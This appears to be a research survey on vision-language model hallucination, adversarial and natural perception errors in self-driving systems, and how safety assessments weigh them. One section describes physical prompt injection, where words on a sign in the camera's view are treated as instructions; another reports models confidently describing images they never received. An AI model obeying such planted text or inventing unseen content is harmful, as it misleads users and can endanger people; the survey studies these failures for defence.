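Training for helpfulness may add to the problem. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* that a version of InternVL3.5-14B went along with misleading questions 24.5% of the time before reinforcement learning and 39.0% after it. Its overall hallucination rate barely changed, from 40.8% to 41.4%, so the training seems mainly to have made the model more likely to agree with the user.

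### Counting invented objects

The two standard measures are CHAIR, for free descriptions, and POPE, for yes-or-no questions. CHAIR, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) defines it, is

CHAIR = (mentioned objects that are absent) / (all mentioned objects)

Suppose a street picture contains a person, a car, a bus and a traffic light. A model writes that a person is waiting at a traffic light while a car and a bus pass a parked bicycle. One of the five objects it mentions, the bicycle, is not in the picture, so its CHAIR score is 1/5, or 20%. A model that wrote only "a car" would score a perfect 0%, so models can score well by saying little. A second version of CHAIR gives the share of descriptions with at least one invented object.

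POPE tests models with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a bicycle in the image?", half of them about absent objects. For the street picture, the questions might cover the four real objects and four absent ones (a bicycle, a lorry, a bench and a dog). If the model's only mistake is to say there is a bicycle, it gets seven of eight right. Its precision is 4/5, its recall is 4/4, and its F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.89. The hardest version is called adversarial, although nobody alters the images. Its questions about absent objects name things that usually appear with what is in the picture, such as skis in a snowboarding scene.

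Early POPE scores are hard to interpret. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, scored the same LLaVA-1.5 run in two ways. The model accepted 12% of the absent objects in the adversarial version when their code read the model's answers, but 56% when the code compared the scores of two tokens that the model never produces at that point. F1 changed by 6.1 points, more than the improvement that five of six surveyed papers had reported for their methods on these questions. None of the six states how it read the answers, so nobody can tell which results the problem affects. POPE's labels also contain errors, and *RePOPE* (2025) found that correcting them changes the ranking of models.

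Newer models still report absent objects on the harder questions. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, measured false "yes" rates of 13.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 12.6% for InternVL3-8B and 15.9% for Llama 3.2 Vision. These rates are no better than LLaVA-1.5's when that model's answers are read correctly. On the POPE questions that Lan and colleagues used, the newer models were 94% to 98% accurate, but LLaVA-1.5 also reached 94%, so those questions no longer separate old models from new ones.

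Zhou and colleagues found hallucination rates of 14.5% for GPT-5.2 and 22.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, both commercial models, on questions about whether an object exists. Across all question types, including attributes and facts, the rates were 27.7% and 32.2%. These rates are probably overestimates. In a sample checked by people, the automatic measure caught 90% of the hallucinations, but its F1 of 0.68 implies that almost half of the answers it flagged contained none.

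CHAIR results for current models are scarcer, because papers on reducing hallucination keep testing the same older models. In November 2026, *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* reported scores of 10.0% for LLaVA-1.5 and 14.2% for InstructBLIP, both 2023 models, after applying its correction. These scores are the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image.

### Answers without an image

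A model can also describe a picture it never received. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 fields, from radiology to street scenes, and sent them to models without any images. On average, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants described the missing picture with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When the prompts included extra instructions that evaluators commonly add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

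The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that did not exist, with 200 requests each for a chest X-ray, brain scan, heart tracing, tissue slide and skin photograph. The model often answered "normal", but it named a disease more often, and some of those diseases, such as heart attack and melanoma, would need urgent treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis.

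Test scores would not reveal the problem. Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. Guessing accounts for part of this. A model that gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right with the image would keep more than 60% of that score by guessing at random. But guessing alone does not explain the result on MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with up to five options. GPT-5.1 got 61.5% right with the images and 43.8% without them, about twice what guessing would give. Models can evidently work out many answers from the wording of the questions.

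A camera in a car or robot can freeze or go dark, and a hospital system can attach the wrong patient's scan. Ahmed and colleagues tested such cases with 1,000 questions from ten fields, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames. They showed each question with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image from another field. When the image was black or wrong, ten open models answered as if it were the right one in 45% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had the lowest rate, did so for 74% of the black images, 38% of the wrong images of the same kind and 24% of the images from another field. Black images apparently fooled it more often because they contain nothing that contradicts the question. An automatic judge classified the answers, and the true rates are lower because human checkers disagreed with about four in ten of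 its positive verdicts.

Letting a model answer "unknown" does not reliably stop it from guessing. When Lan and colleagues added that option and covered the pictures in heavy noise, Qwen3-VL-32B chose it 81% of the time and Qwen3-VL-8B never did. With no image, the 32B model never chose it either.

### Altered images and printed instructions

Attackers can use the same gradient methods on vision-language models as on classifiers and detectors. Many vision-language models also share a few public image encoders, and Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Embodied AI* that a weakness in a shared encoder passes to every model and robot built on it.

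Attempts to make descriptions generally less accurate have had modest effects. Wang, Zhang and colleagues made almost invisible changes to images and used GPT-4 to judge how four open models from 2023 described them. The share of hallucinated words was already between 53% and 72% on clean images, and the attack raised it by four to six percentage points. Random noise of the same size did nearly as much on InstructBLIP, adding 5.3 points compared with 5.9 for the attack, but the attack was clearly stronger on Shikra. Images altered using an open model also raised the rate by 3.4 points on GPT-4o mini and 5.3 on Gemini 1.5 Flash, two commercial models from 2024. Ordinary hallucination was a much larger source of false statements in these models than the attack.

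Attackers can also mislead a model with text placed in the scene. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how a model can read words on a sign or label and treat them as an instruction, even though they did not come from its user. The attacker only has to put the text in the camera's view and needs no access to the software. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested such attacks on models for wearable assistants and found them most effective when the model had to make a judgement or give directions, for example towards an exit. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) studied robots that plan with language models. Its success rates are an upper limit, because the researchers passed the text straight to the language model, and a system reading it through a camera would misread some of it.

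In an attack that uses misleading text, the model may see everything correctly but follow words it should ignore, so better vision would not help and might make the attack easier. Designers cannot simply tell a robot to ignore all writing, because it should obey a sign that warns of a wet floor.

### Do natural and induced errors share a cause?

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Priors*, argue that many hallucinations start in the image features, and that tiny perturbations exploit the same weakness. They altered images just enough to turn a correct answer into a hallucinated one, then trained models to tell the altered images from the originals. If both errors had a common cause, this should also reduce hallucination on ordinary images. Accuracy on the adversarial POPE questions did rise in all three models, but the precision and recall figures imply quite different changes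 in the two kinds of error:

| Model | Absent objects accepted, before | After | Real objects missed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 35% | 22% | 9% | 10% |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 39% | 17% | 21% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5% | 10% | 22% | 15% |

LLaVA-1.5 invented far fewer objects and missed hardly any more, which supports a common cause. MiniGPT-4 invented fewer but missed more. Qwen2.5-VL, the newest of the three, invented twice as many objects as before, and its accuracy rose only because it missed fewer real ones. For that model, the training seems to have made "yes" more likely in general. (The 35% for LLaVA-1.5 is also almost three times the rate that Jayakumar and Thilak measured, another sign of how little POPE scores from different papers can be compared.)

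Evidence suggests that the fault often occurs after the image encoder. *NoLan* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5's encoder alone on pictures where the full model had hallucinated an object. The encoder usually detected correctly whether the object was present, so the language model had failed to use available information. Xu and colleagues' experiments show that the encoder matters too. Degrading the image or using a weaker encoder lowered average accuracy from 84.2% to between 73.9% and 82.2%, and using a stronger encoder raised it to 86.4%.

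The margin reconciles these findings fairly well, because it can cross zero either when an altered image weakens the visual evidence or when a strong expectation outweighs intact evidence. If so, an attacker should need a smaller change to the image to make a model report skis in a snowboarding scene than to make it report a giraffe there. Comparing the sizes of those changes would be a better test of a common cause than measuring POPE accuracy after training.

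Misleading text probably works differently. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked models to describe, for example, four waterlilies in a picture of three. The models often corrected the number when it was small and accepted it when it was large. Switching off a few attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, cut the error by at least 40%. Those heads helped copy the prompt, a process that has little to do with weak image features. Text printed in an image enters through the image encoder instead of the prompt, so switching off the same heads may not reduce the errors it causes.

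### What the remedies cost

Liu and colleagues reduced hallucination by finding the parts of each network that were most active in wrong answers and suppressing their activity. In the best case, this removed 76% of invented objects and lowered accuracy by at most two points. It also reduced false relations between objects, but not wrong attributes such as colour.

Methods that reduce natural hallucination may not work against an attacker. OPERA, which discourages the model from relying too heavily on a few earlier tokens, cut MiniGPT-4's share of hallucinated words from 63% to 46% on clean images, but the attack by Wang, Zhang and colleagues raised it to 64%. OPERA kept most of its benefit on LLaVA-1.5, where the share was 72% without it, 52% with it, and at most 58% with it under attack. Stopping each answer before the unreliable part began also reduced hallucination, but it shortened answers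 by 45% and lowered their rated quality by 64%.

Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline questions when the image is missing or wrong, cases that ordinary training leaves out. They paired each question with its correct image, a black image and two wrong images, and the correct response to the last three was to decline. Across ten models, the rate of unsupported answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Training on refusals without wrong images did not produce this drop.

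Training a model to refuse when an image is missing or wrong also makes it refuse more good images. Over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unsupported answers fell from 45% to 9% on average, while needless refusals rose from 3% to 15%. If one image in 1,000 is missing or wrong, the trained model prevents about 0.36 unsupported answers per 1,000 questions and adds about 122 refusals. The training is then worthwhile only if an unsupported answer does at least about 340 times as much harm as a needless refusal. That could be true of a false cancer diagnosis, if a refusal just sends the scan to a radiologist, but it is unlikely for an assistant that describes holiday photographs.

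Simple software checks can provide much of the benefit of this training. The training cut unsupported answers on black images from 74% to 0.4%, but a few lines of ordinary code can detect a missing or black image without causing any refusals of good ones. Wrong images of the same kind as the correct one are a harder problem, and training reduced unsupported answers on those only from 38% to 24%. A hospital could catch many of these mismatches by checking that the patient number stored with the scan matches the one in the request.

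## Attacks, natural shifts and injected errors measured on the same systems

Most of the attacks and ordinary errors described so far were measured on different models, with different images and scoring methods, so it is hard to tell which kind is worse. Two benchmarks from 2025 measured both on the same detectors. A simulation study from 2026 altered the list of objects that a car's perception software passes to its controller, without modeling what caused the errors.

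### Computed attacks and bad weather

*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested FCOS3D and PGD-Det, two detectors that estimate 3D boxes from camera images. (PGD-Det is unrelated to the PGD attack.) The images came from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 5 brightness levels out of 255. For natural shifts, software added weather effects or camera faults to the images, at a strength drawn at random from five levels. The scores are mean average precision.

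| Condition | FCOS3D | PGD-Det |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 29.8 | 31.7 |
| FGSM attack (one step) | 8.3 | 8.8 |
| PGD attack (ten steps) | 3.9 | 19.6 |
| C&W attack (Carlini and Wagner's method) | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Snow | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Rain | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| Fog | 18.0 | 17.5 |
| Strong sunlight | 27.3 | 30.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Motion blur | 9.3 | 8.2 |

Snow did about as much damage as the strongest attack, and sunlight did almost none. The sunlight result is hard to reconcile with the crashes in glare that NHTSA is investigating, but the simulated sunlight is probably much milder than a low sun shining straight into the lens.

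Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe their second benchmark in *Safety2Drive*. It uses the driving simulator CARLA to test YOLOv5 on camera images and the detector PointPillars on lidar data. The researchers subjected six driving scenarios to both the attacks and the weather, with the weather set to severity 3 out of 5. The table gives the average precision over those six scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 1.

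| Condition | YOLOv5 (camera) | PointPillars (lidar) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| FGSM attack | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| PGD attack | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Simulated patch | 0.66 | Not tested |
| Simulated camouflage | 0.77 | Not tested |
| Snow | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Rain | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Fog | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Strong sunlight | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.30 | 0.45 |

On this benchmark, whether attacks or weather did more harm depended on the sensor. Every kind of weather harmed the camera detector more than the PGD attack did, while both attacks harmed the lidar detector more than any weather did.

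These scores measure only car detection. In the scenario where a pedestrian suddenly crosses, YOLOv5's score fell from 0.88 to 0.07 in snow, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether it found the pedestrian.

The PGD attacks also look too weak. With the same budget, PGD should do at least about as much damage as the single FGSM step. It did much less on both PGD-Det and YOLOv5, which suggests its settings were poorly chosen. A capable attacker could probably push those scores lower than the tables show.

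### Whether the severities are comparable

A budget of 5 brightness levels and "severity 3" snow have no common unit. One way to put attacks and corruptions on the same scale is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of how much an image has changed:

PSNR = −20 log₁₀(d)

Here d is the root-mean-square change in pixel values, with the full brightness range set to 1. An attack with a budget of 5/255 has d of at most 0.0196, so its PSNR is at least 34 decibels. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) describes the usual five-level corruption scale as running from about 25 decibels at severity 1 to between 12 and 14 at severity 5. The typical change is therefore about 14 brightness levels at severity 1 and 57 at severity 5. If the driving benchmarks use similar levels, even their mildest corruption changes the image almost three times as much as the attack.

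Matching the amount of change wouldn't make the comparison fair either, because a computed change will nearly always do more damage at equal size. Safety depends on how often a car meets fog of a given density or an attacker with a given budget, which neither scale measures.

*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* warns that severity levels are comparable within one type of corruption but don't represent equal difficulty across types. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) found that corruptions designed to stress detectors generally lowered their scores more than those modelled on ordinary loss of image quality.

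Some researchers set the severity of corruptions and attacks by how much they reduce a model's performance. In *RESBev*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a repair method on seven natural corruptions and three attacks, at levels chosen to avoid "excessive performance drops". This is sensible for comparing repair methods, since there is little to compare if the model detects nothing. But because the researchers partly determined the size of the drops, the results can't be used to rank natural corruptions against attacks.

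Comparing models under the same disturbance is safer, though the results don't carry over well to other disturbances. In *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a benchmark for models that drive from camera images, the best of three published models on clean images was the worst under heavy blur, and a different model was the worst on very dark images. A manufacturer that chose a model by its score on clean images or in one kind of bad weather could easily choose wrongly.

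### How much of a patch's effect is just the patch

The physical tests by Li, Liu and colleagues are more useful than the weather tables because they compare random patterns with optimised ones. The researchers covered part or all of a simulated car with one type of pattern or the other and measured how well a detector still found the car. They used YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, not the 3D detectors, so the scores can't be compared with the weather results. The table gives YOLOv5's average precision for cars, using the more effective of two camouflage methods.

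| Test | Unaltered car | Random pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, map Town04 | 99.8 | 24.3 | 16.5 |
| Patch, map Town03 | 99.1 | 58.2 | 37.2 |
| Full camouflage, map Town04 | 99.8 | 98.2 | 56.2 |
| Full camouflage, map Town03 | 99.1 | 95.6 | 49.5 |

The paper concludes that patches are more effective than camouflage, and the final scores support this, but most of the patch's effect came from putting any patch on the car, even a random one. Optimising the patch lowered the score by a further 8 and 21 points, while optimising the camouflage lowered it by 42 and 46. A large advertisement on the back of a van might therefore cause some of the same misses without an attacker. On Town03, however, a random patch lowered YOLOv3's score only from 99.3 to 95.9.

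### From detector scores to driving

Both benchmarks include driving tests, but the attacked detectors don't drive the car in either. Li, Liu and colleagues trained a nearby vehicle to cause collisions, which tests planning in hostile traffic. This raised the collision rate of a rule-based autopilot from 1% to 17% on one map and from 0% to 21% on another. *Safety2Drive* scores four driving systems only on unaltered scenarios. Neither benchmark can be used to work out how many crashes a fall from 0.86 to 0.20 would cause.

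Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested how camera attacks affect driving in *AD2*. They ran two end-to-end systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a simulated 1,130-metre route with dense traffic. They altered the camera images and left the other sensors alone. One attack blurred the images, as sound waves can do by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. Another added small computed changes meant to create ghost objects, and a third added coloured stripes like those from electromagnetic interference.

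The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each incident, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. These are Transfuser's scores with a budget of 8 for the ghost objects and the most severe stripes:

| Images altered | Blur | Ghost objects | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Every frame | 0.1 | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| Every 4th frame | 18 | 21.6 | 100 |
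| Every 11th frame | 36 | 60 | 21.6 |

Blurring frames more often made the driving steadily worse, but adding stripes to every fourth frame had no effect, while adding them to every eleventh did a lot of damage. Chance probably explains much of this. A score of 60 matches one collision with a vehicle, 36 matches two and 21.6 matches three, so the position of a single car can change the score by 40 points. Sahu and colleagues suggest that it also matters whether a stripe crosses something important in the image.

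The near-zero scores in the second row do not distinguish between two opposite failures. With blur in every frame, the car completed 65% of the route but had a long series of incidents. With stripes in every frame, it committed no infractions because it moved only about 3 metres. A stranded car is far less dangerous than one that keeps hitting things. The scores in *Safety2Drive* have the same problem. LMDrive had the best average score but completed only 2% of the route in two of the eight scenarios.

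Interfuser, which has a separate controller that enforces safety rules, was generally less affected by the attacks. It scored 74 on the unaltered route because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, yet it scored 100 with some of the attacks. This is another reason not to read much into individual results.

Sahu and colleagues simulated the sound attack by blurring the images. A camera shaking on a rough road could produce a similar blur, so their results give some evidence about one natural shift, although they did not test natural shifts.

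### Altering the object list

Nascimento and colleagues injected errors without modelling their cause. Their simulated car must cross a one-way street at an intersection without traffic lights. Five vehicles with right of way approach from the left at up to 54 km/h. The controller predicts when the intersection will be free, picks the nearest gap that the car can reach without speeding, and adjusts throttle and brake to arrive in the middle of it.

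The simulator knows where every vehicle is. The researchers hid whatever the car could not see from its position, added some ordinary sensor error, and passed the rest to the controller. In about half of the runs they then altered the list in one of six ways:

- Missed detection removes one of the first three crossing cars.
- Blind region removes every car within a strip 40, 50 or 60 degrees wide on the left.
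- Angular drift rotates all positions by 5, 10, 20 or 25 degrees to the left or right, as a badly aligned camera would.
- Phantom perception adds a car that does not exist.
- Latency delays the list by about 0.29 or 0.58 seconds.
- Linear drift multiplies every car's distance from the intersection by the same random factor between 0 and 2.

The six types have 20 configurations, including variants. The researchers combined each configuration with five error probabilities, from 1% to 50%, and two ways of timing the error, for 200 conditions. They ran each condition about 50 times with injection on, for 9,661 runs, and did another 8,695 runs with it off.

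The results are odds ratios. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and an odds ratio is the odds under one condition divided by the odds under another. The paper rounds the baseline odds of a collision to 0.01, but its other statistics imply about 0.013, or a collision in 1.3% of runs. Missed detection has an odds ratio of 5.20, so it raises the odds of a collision to 5.20 × 0.013 = 0.068, which is a probability of 0.068/1.068, or 6.3%. This is almost five times the baseline probability, close to the odds ratio because collisions are rare here. With a baseline of 50%, the same odds ratio would have given a probability of 84%.

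| Injected error | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Runs with a collision | Fall in minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | 1.3% | – |
| Missed detection | 5.20 | 3.91 to 6.88 | 6.3% | 1.42 m |
| Blind region | 4.92 | 3.69 to 6.54 | 6.0% | 1.85 m |
| Angular drift | 2.52 | 1.94 to 3.27 | 3.2% | 1.72 m |
| Phantom perception | 2.23 | 1.53 to 3.17 | 2.8% | 1.60 m |
| Latency | 1.81 | 1.11 to 2.81 | 2.3% | 1.11 m |
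| Linear drift | 1.46 | 0.68 to 2.74 | 1.9% | 1.52 m |

The intervals for missed detection and the blind region lie entirely above those for the other four errors, so losing a car from the list was clearly worse in this test than misplacing one or adding a phantom one. The order within each group is uncertain. The effect of linear drift was not statistically significant, and with only about 500 runs, it could be anywhere from harmless to worse than a phantom car.

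### Rare errors and lasting ones

Collisions became more common as the error probability rose. The odds of a collision did not differ significantly from the baseline at 1% and 5%, but were 2.36 times the baseline at 10%, 3.47 times at 25% and 8.53 times at 50%.

The effect of error timing is harder to interpret. In "intermittent" runs, the software decided whether to inject the error separately in each control cycle, about 69 times a second. In "permanent" runs, it decided once at the start, and any error injected lasted until the end. The odds ratios were 2.34 for intermittent errors and 3.86 for permanent ones, so permanent errors appear somewhat worse.

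Lasting errors are probably much worse than the reported ratio implies. The five probabilities average 18.2%, so more than four fifths of the "permanent" runs contained no injected error, while nearly every intermittent run contained some. If the error-free runs had collisions at the baseline rate, about 20% of the runs with a lasting error must have ended in a collision to produce the reported ratio. This supports the view that persistent causes, such as glare or a sticker on a sign, are more dangerous than random flicker.

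The distance results are doubtful by the same arithmetic. The minimum distance between the car and the nearest crossing vehicle averaged 8.62 metres in the baseline runs and 7.02 metres with injection switched on. In permanent runs it fell by 1.73 metres. For errors in only 18.2% of those runs to explain the whole fall, the distance in each affected run would have had to shrink by about 9.5 metres on average, which is more than the baseline distance of 8.62 metres. The fall was also almost the same at an error probability of 1% (1.62 metres) as at 50% (1.77 metres).

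Much of the fall must therefore come from some other difference between the baseline runs and the rest. Nascimento and colleagues noticed the lack of a trend themselves, and recommend that future studies record how many errors actually occurred. The collision results look more reliable, since they return to the baseline when errors are rare. Comparisons between error types are more reliable still, because they don't depend on the baseline runs. The odds of a collision were 2.3 times as high with a missed car as with a phantom.

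### One intersection and one mix of errors

Each odds ratio is an average over the variants the researchers chose. Traffic came from the left, and rotating the positions to the left had no significant effect on collisions at any angle. Rotating them 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23. If the study had included only rotations to the right, the odds ratio for angular drift would have been about 4.4, close to that for the blind region. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, but half that delay had no significant effect.

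The choice of target mattered even more. Errors involving the first crossing car, whether missed or phantom, led to collisions in about 7% of runs. The same errors involving the third car did so in 0.3%, fewer than with no injected error. The cause of an error therefore can't be ignored entirely, because it affects which car is involved. An average over cars is a reasonable estimate of the harm from glare, which hides whichever car happens to be in front of the sun, but it would underestimate the harm from an attacker who understood the intersection and would therefore hide the first car.

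A different scene can also change which errors are harmful. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) simulated cars that share their detections, with one of them sending false data. Moving a vehicle's reported position by at most half a metre was enough to put it in the victim's lane, which made the victim brake on a clear road. Moving a stopped vehicle's reported position out of the lane in the same way suppressed braking, and in the worst case the victim was still travelling at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before impact. At the intersection, much larger distance errors had no significant effect on collisions.

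An intersection is a reasonable place to start because Nascimento and colleagues found that, in US crash reports for cars with automated driving or driver assistance, 34.8% of crashes with alleged injuries happened at intersections, excluding parked and stationary cars. But 27.6% happened on highways, where a car mostly follows other traffic. The controller was also deliberately simple, with no emergency braking or driver to catch its mistakes.

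### Nothing behind the car

The simulation has no vehicle behind the automated car, so braking hard for a phantom carries no risk of a rear-end collision, the main danger of false braking on real roads. The odds ratio of 2.23 covers only collisions with crossing traffic, which may have happened because a phantom led the controller to choose a worse gap. If the car stopped and never crossed, the run ended without a collision. The ranking is therefore good evidence that misses are worse than phantoms at this intersection, but it doesn't establish how dangerous phantoms are in general.

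In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) injected similar errors into highway driving. The car crashed in 27.3% of runs in which the vehicle ahead vanished from the object list for more than 0.4 seconds, and in none of the runs without errors. The crashes happened after the vehicle reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and braked an average of 0.6 seconds late. Uber's system in Tempe also discarded earlier data about an object, but it did so when the object's label changed.

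Phantoms caused emergency braking in 41.8% of the highway runs but no collisions. In 38.7% of the affected runs, the time gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds immediately afterwards. This is presumably the gap behind the braking vehicle, since braking normally widens the gap in front. Ganiuly and colleagues call this a significant risk of rear-end collisions but do not estimate how many crashes would result. Nearly three quarters of the phantoms that triggered braking lasted less than 0.3 seconds, so a short wait for confirmation could have filtered out most of them, though it would also delay reactions to real obstacles.

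Adding a following car to the simulation would not be enough if that car drove too well. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) placed a car controlled by a standard driver model behind a braking leader. With default settings the cars never made contact, because the model kept very large gaps. The test needed aggressive drivers and the short gaps seen in real traffic to be informative. A simulation with only one realistic follower would still miss some of the danger. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) describes how each driver in a line reacts a little later than the one in front, so the first may stop in time and a later one may not.

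### Harm per error and number of errors

The injection study adds every type of error to the object list with the same probabilities, so it measures how much harm each type does once it is there but does not measure how often real detectors produce it. That frequency matters just as much. In the model from *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), which takes the failure rate of perception as an input, accidents were visibly more likely at a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 than at 1 in 10,000.

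At the simulated intersection, injecting missed detections added about 5 collisions per 100 runs, and injecting phantoms added about 1.5. Phantoms would do as much total harm as misses if they were a little over three times as common. A manufacturer could easily exceed that ratio by lowering its confidence threshold. In the earlier example with 100 pedestrians, the lower threshold changed the ratio from six misses per false box to three false boxes per miss. If a line of cars were following, each phantom would do more harm, so fewer phantoms would be enough to match the harm from misses.

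## How a safety assessment weighs attacks against ordinary errors

A car manufacturer with a limited budget has to decide how much of it to spend on fog and how much on stickers. Detector scores can't settle this, because they leave out how often each condition occurs and what the car does after an error. A safety assessment therefore estimates the harm from each source over a period such as a year:

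expected harm = exposure × chance of a wrong output × chance of an unsafe action × severity

Exposure is the number of times the cars meet the condition. The chance of an unsafe action applies only when the output was wrong, and severity is the average harm when the action is unsafe.

### Ten altered signs

Suppose a manufacturer's cars pass stop signs a billion times a year. Somebody alters one sign, and the cars pass it 10,000 times before the road authority replaces it. The numbers here are invented.

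| | Ordinary signs | One altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| Passages in a year | 1,000,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that the car misses the sign | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Misses | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a miss leads to an unsafe action | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Unsafe events | 10 | 1 |

The altered sign accounts for only 1 in 100,000 passages but adds 10% to the year's unsafe events. If severity is the same, ten altered signs would do as much harm as all the ordinary misses. Which problem is bigger therefore depends on how many signs people alter, and no test of the car can measure that. Attacks cause 1% of the harm if people alter one sign every ten years, and 91% if they alter 100 a year.

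The break-even point of ten signs also depends on the other numbers. An attacker can choose a junction with heavy cross traffic, and if one miss in 100 is unsafe there, a single altered sign matches the ordinary total. But if 1,000 of the cars pass the sign each day and the authority replaces it after one day instead of ten, matching that total takes 100 altered signs. Cars that remember a sign after detecting it once would also be harder to fool than those in the table.

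### What sampling can show

Engineers can measure the ordinary miss rate by sampling. If cars pass n randomly chosen signs and miss none, the true miss rate r is probably low, though not necessarily zero. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives

r ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher miss rate, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance, so the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. To show that the cars miss fewer than 1 sign in 100,000, they need 300,000 passages without a miss. A detector that misses exactly 1 in 100,000 would pass this test only one time in 20, and one that is ten times better would pass about three times in four.

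Ten unsafe events in a billion passages is a rate of 1 in 100 million, and showing that directly would take 300 million passages without an unsafe event. Engineers need far fewer passages if they separately bound the rate of misses and the rate at which misses lead to unsafe actions. Finding no misses in 300,000 passages bounds the first rate at 1 in 100,000, and finding no unsafe actions after 3,000 simulated misses bounds the second at 1 in 1,000. The bounds multiply to 1 in 100 million, and both hold with at least 90% confidence.

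This only works if the simulated misses resemble real ones. Fog can hide the sign from the detector and the crossing traffic from the driver, so a real miss may be more dangerous than one inserted at random in clear weather. The sample also has to match the conditions in which people drive. If 1% of passages are in snow, 300,000 passages without a miss include only 3,000 in snow, so the miss rate in snow could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

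Engineers can test a particular sticker in the same way, but the attacker decides how many signs to put it on. Companies can at least estimate how common past attacks were. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, recommend auditing a random sample of a model's predictions, which puts an upper limit on that frequency. If people looked at 300,000 random passages and saw no altered sign, such signs probably made up less than 1 in 100,000 passages that year, or about one altered sign in the example. The whole comparison depends on this number, and estimating it takes a modest amount of work. But the result holds only for the year sampled, because attacks, unlike fog, might become more common after somebody posts a video about them.

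### The case for ordinary errors

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most research on small perturbations had little to do with security. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make changes nobody could notice, and found no convincing example. For example, an attacker who wants cars to run a stop sign can knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works against any detector, in any light and from any angle.

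Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing signs, for example by checking a map or watching for cross traffic. These measures reduce the chance that a missed sign leads to an unsafe action, whatever caused the miss. If they halve that chance, the total from ordinary errors in the example falls from ten events to five, and each altered sign causes half an event on average instead of one. The manufacturer doesn't need to know how many signs people will alter to benefit from these measures.

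Hardening the detector against attacks is less worthwhile if it makes ordinary errors more common. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for the model to get an ordinary image wrong. A defence that increases ordinary errors makes this attack succeed more often.

Raff and colleagues calculate how much accuracy a defence can afford to lose. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that attackers have altered, and z the accuracy that the hardened model loses. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that no attack gives the hardened one more than its usual error rate, and, in the simplest case, that all errors cost the same. The hardened model is then better only if

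z < pA

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate on unaltered inputs, and attackers alter 1% of inputs and fool it every time, its overall accuracy is 94.05%. A hardened model has to be more accurate than that across all inputs to be the better choice, ignoring the extra cost of training it.

The stop-sign example leaves much less room for added errors. One altered sign causes 1,000 misses, so a detector that prevented all of them could add at most 1,000 misses on the other billion passages without increasing the total. Its miss rate there could rise only from 1 in 100,000 to 1.1 in 100,000. Adversarial training typically lowers accuracy on single images by a percentage point or more. The loss per sign is smaller because a car sees each sign in many frames, but the manufacturer would have to show that it was small enough.

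Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of image classifiers in which one defended model is worth using only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. At that rate, people would have to alter about 7,100 signs in the example. The percentage doesn't transfer directly from classifiers to cars, but the gap is very large. A second defended model resisted attacks better than the undefended model and was more accurate on clean images than the first defended model, but it was not the best choice at any attack rate. The undefended model was better when attacks were rare, and the first defended model was better when they were common.

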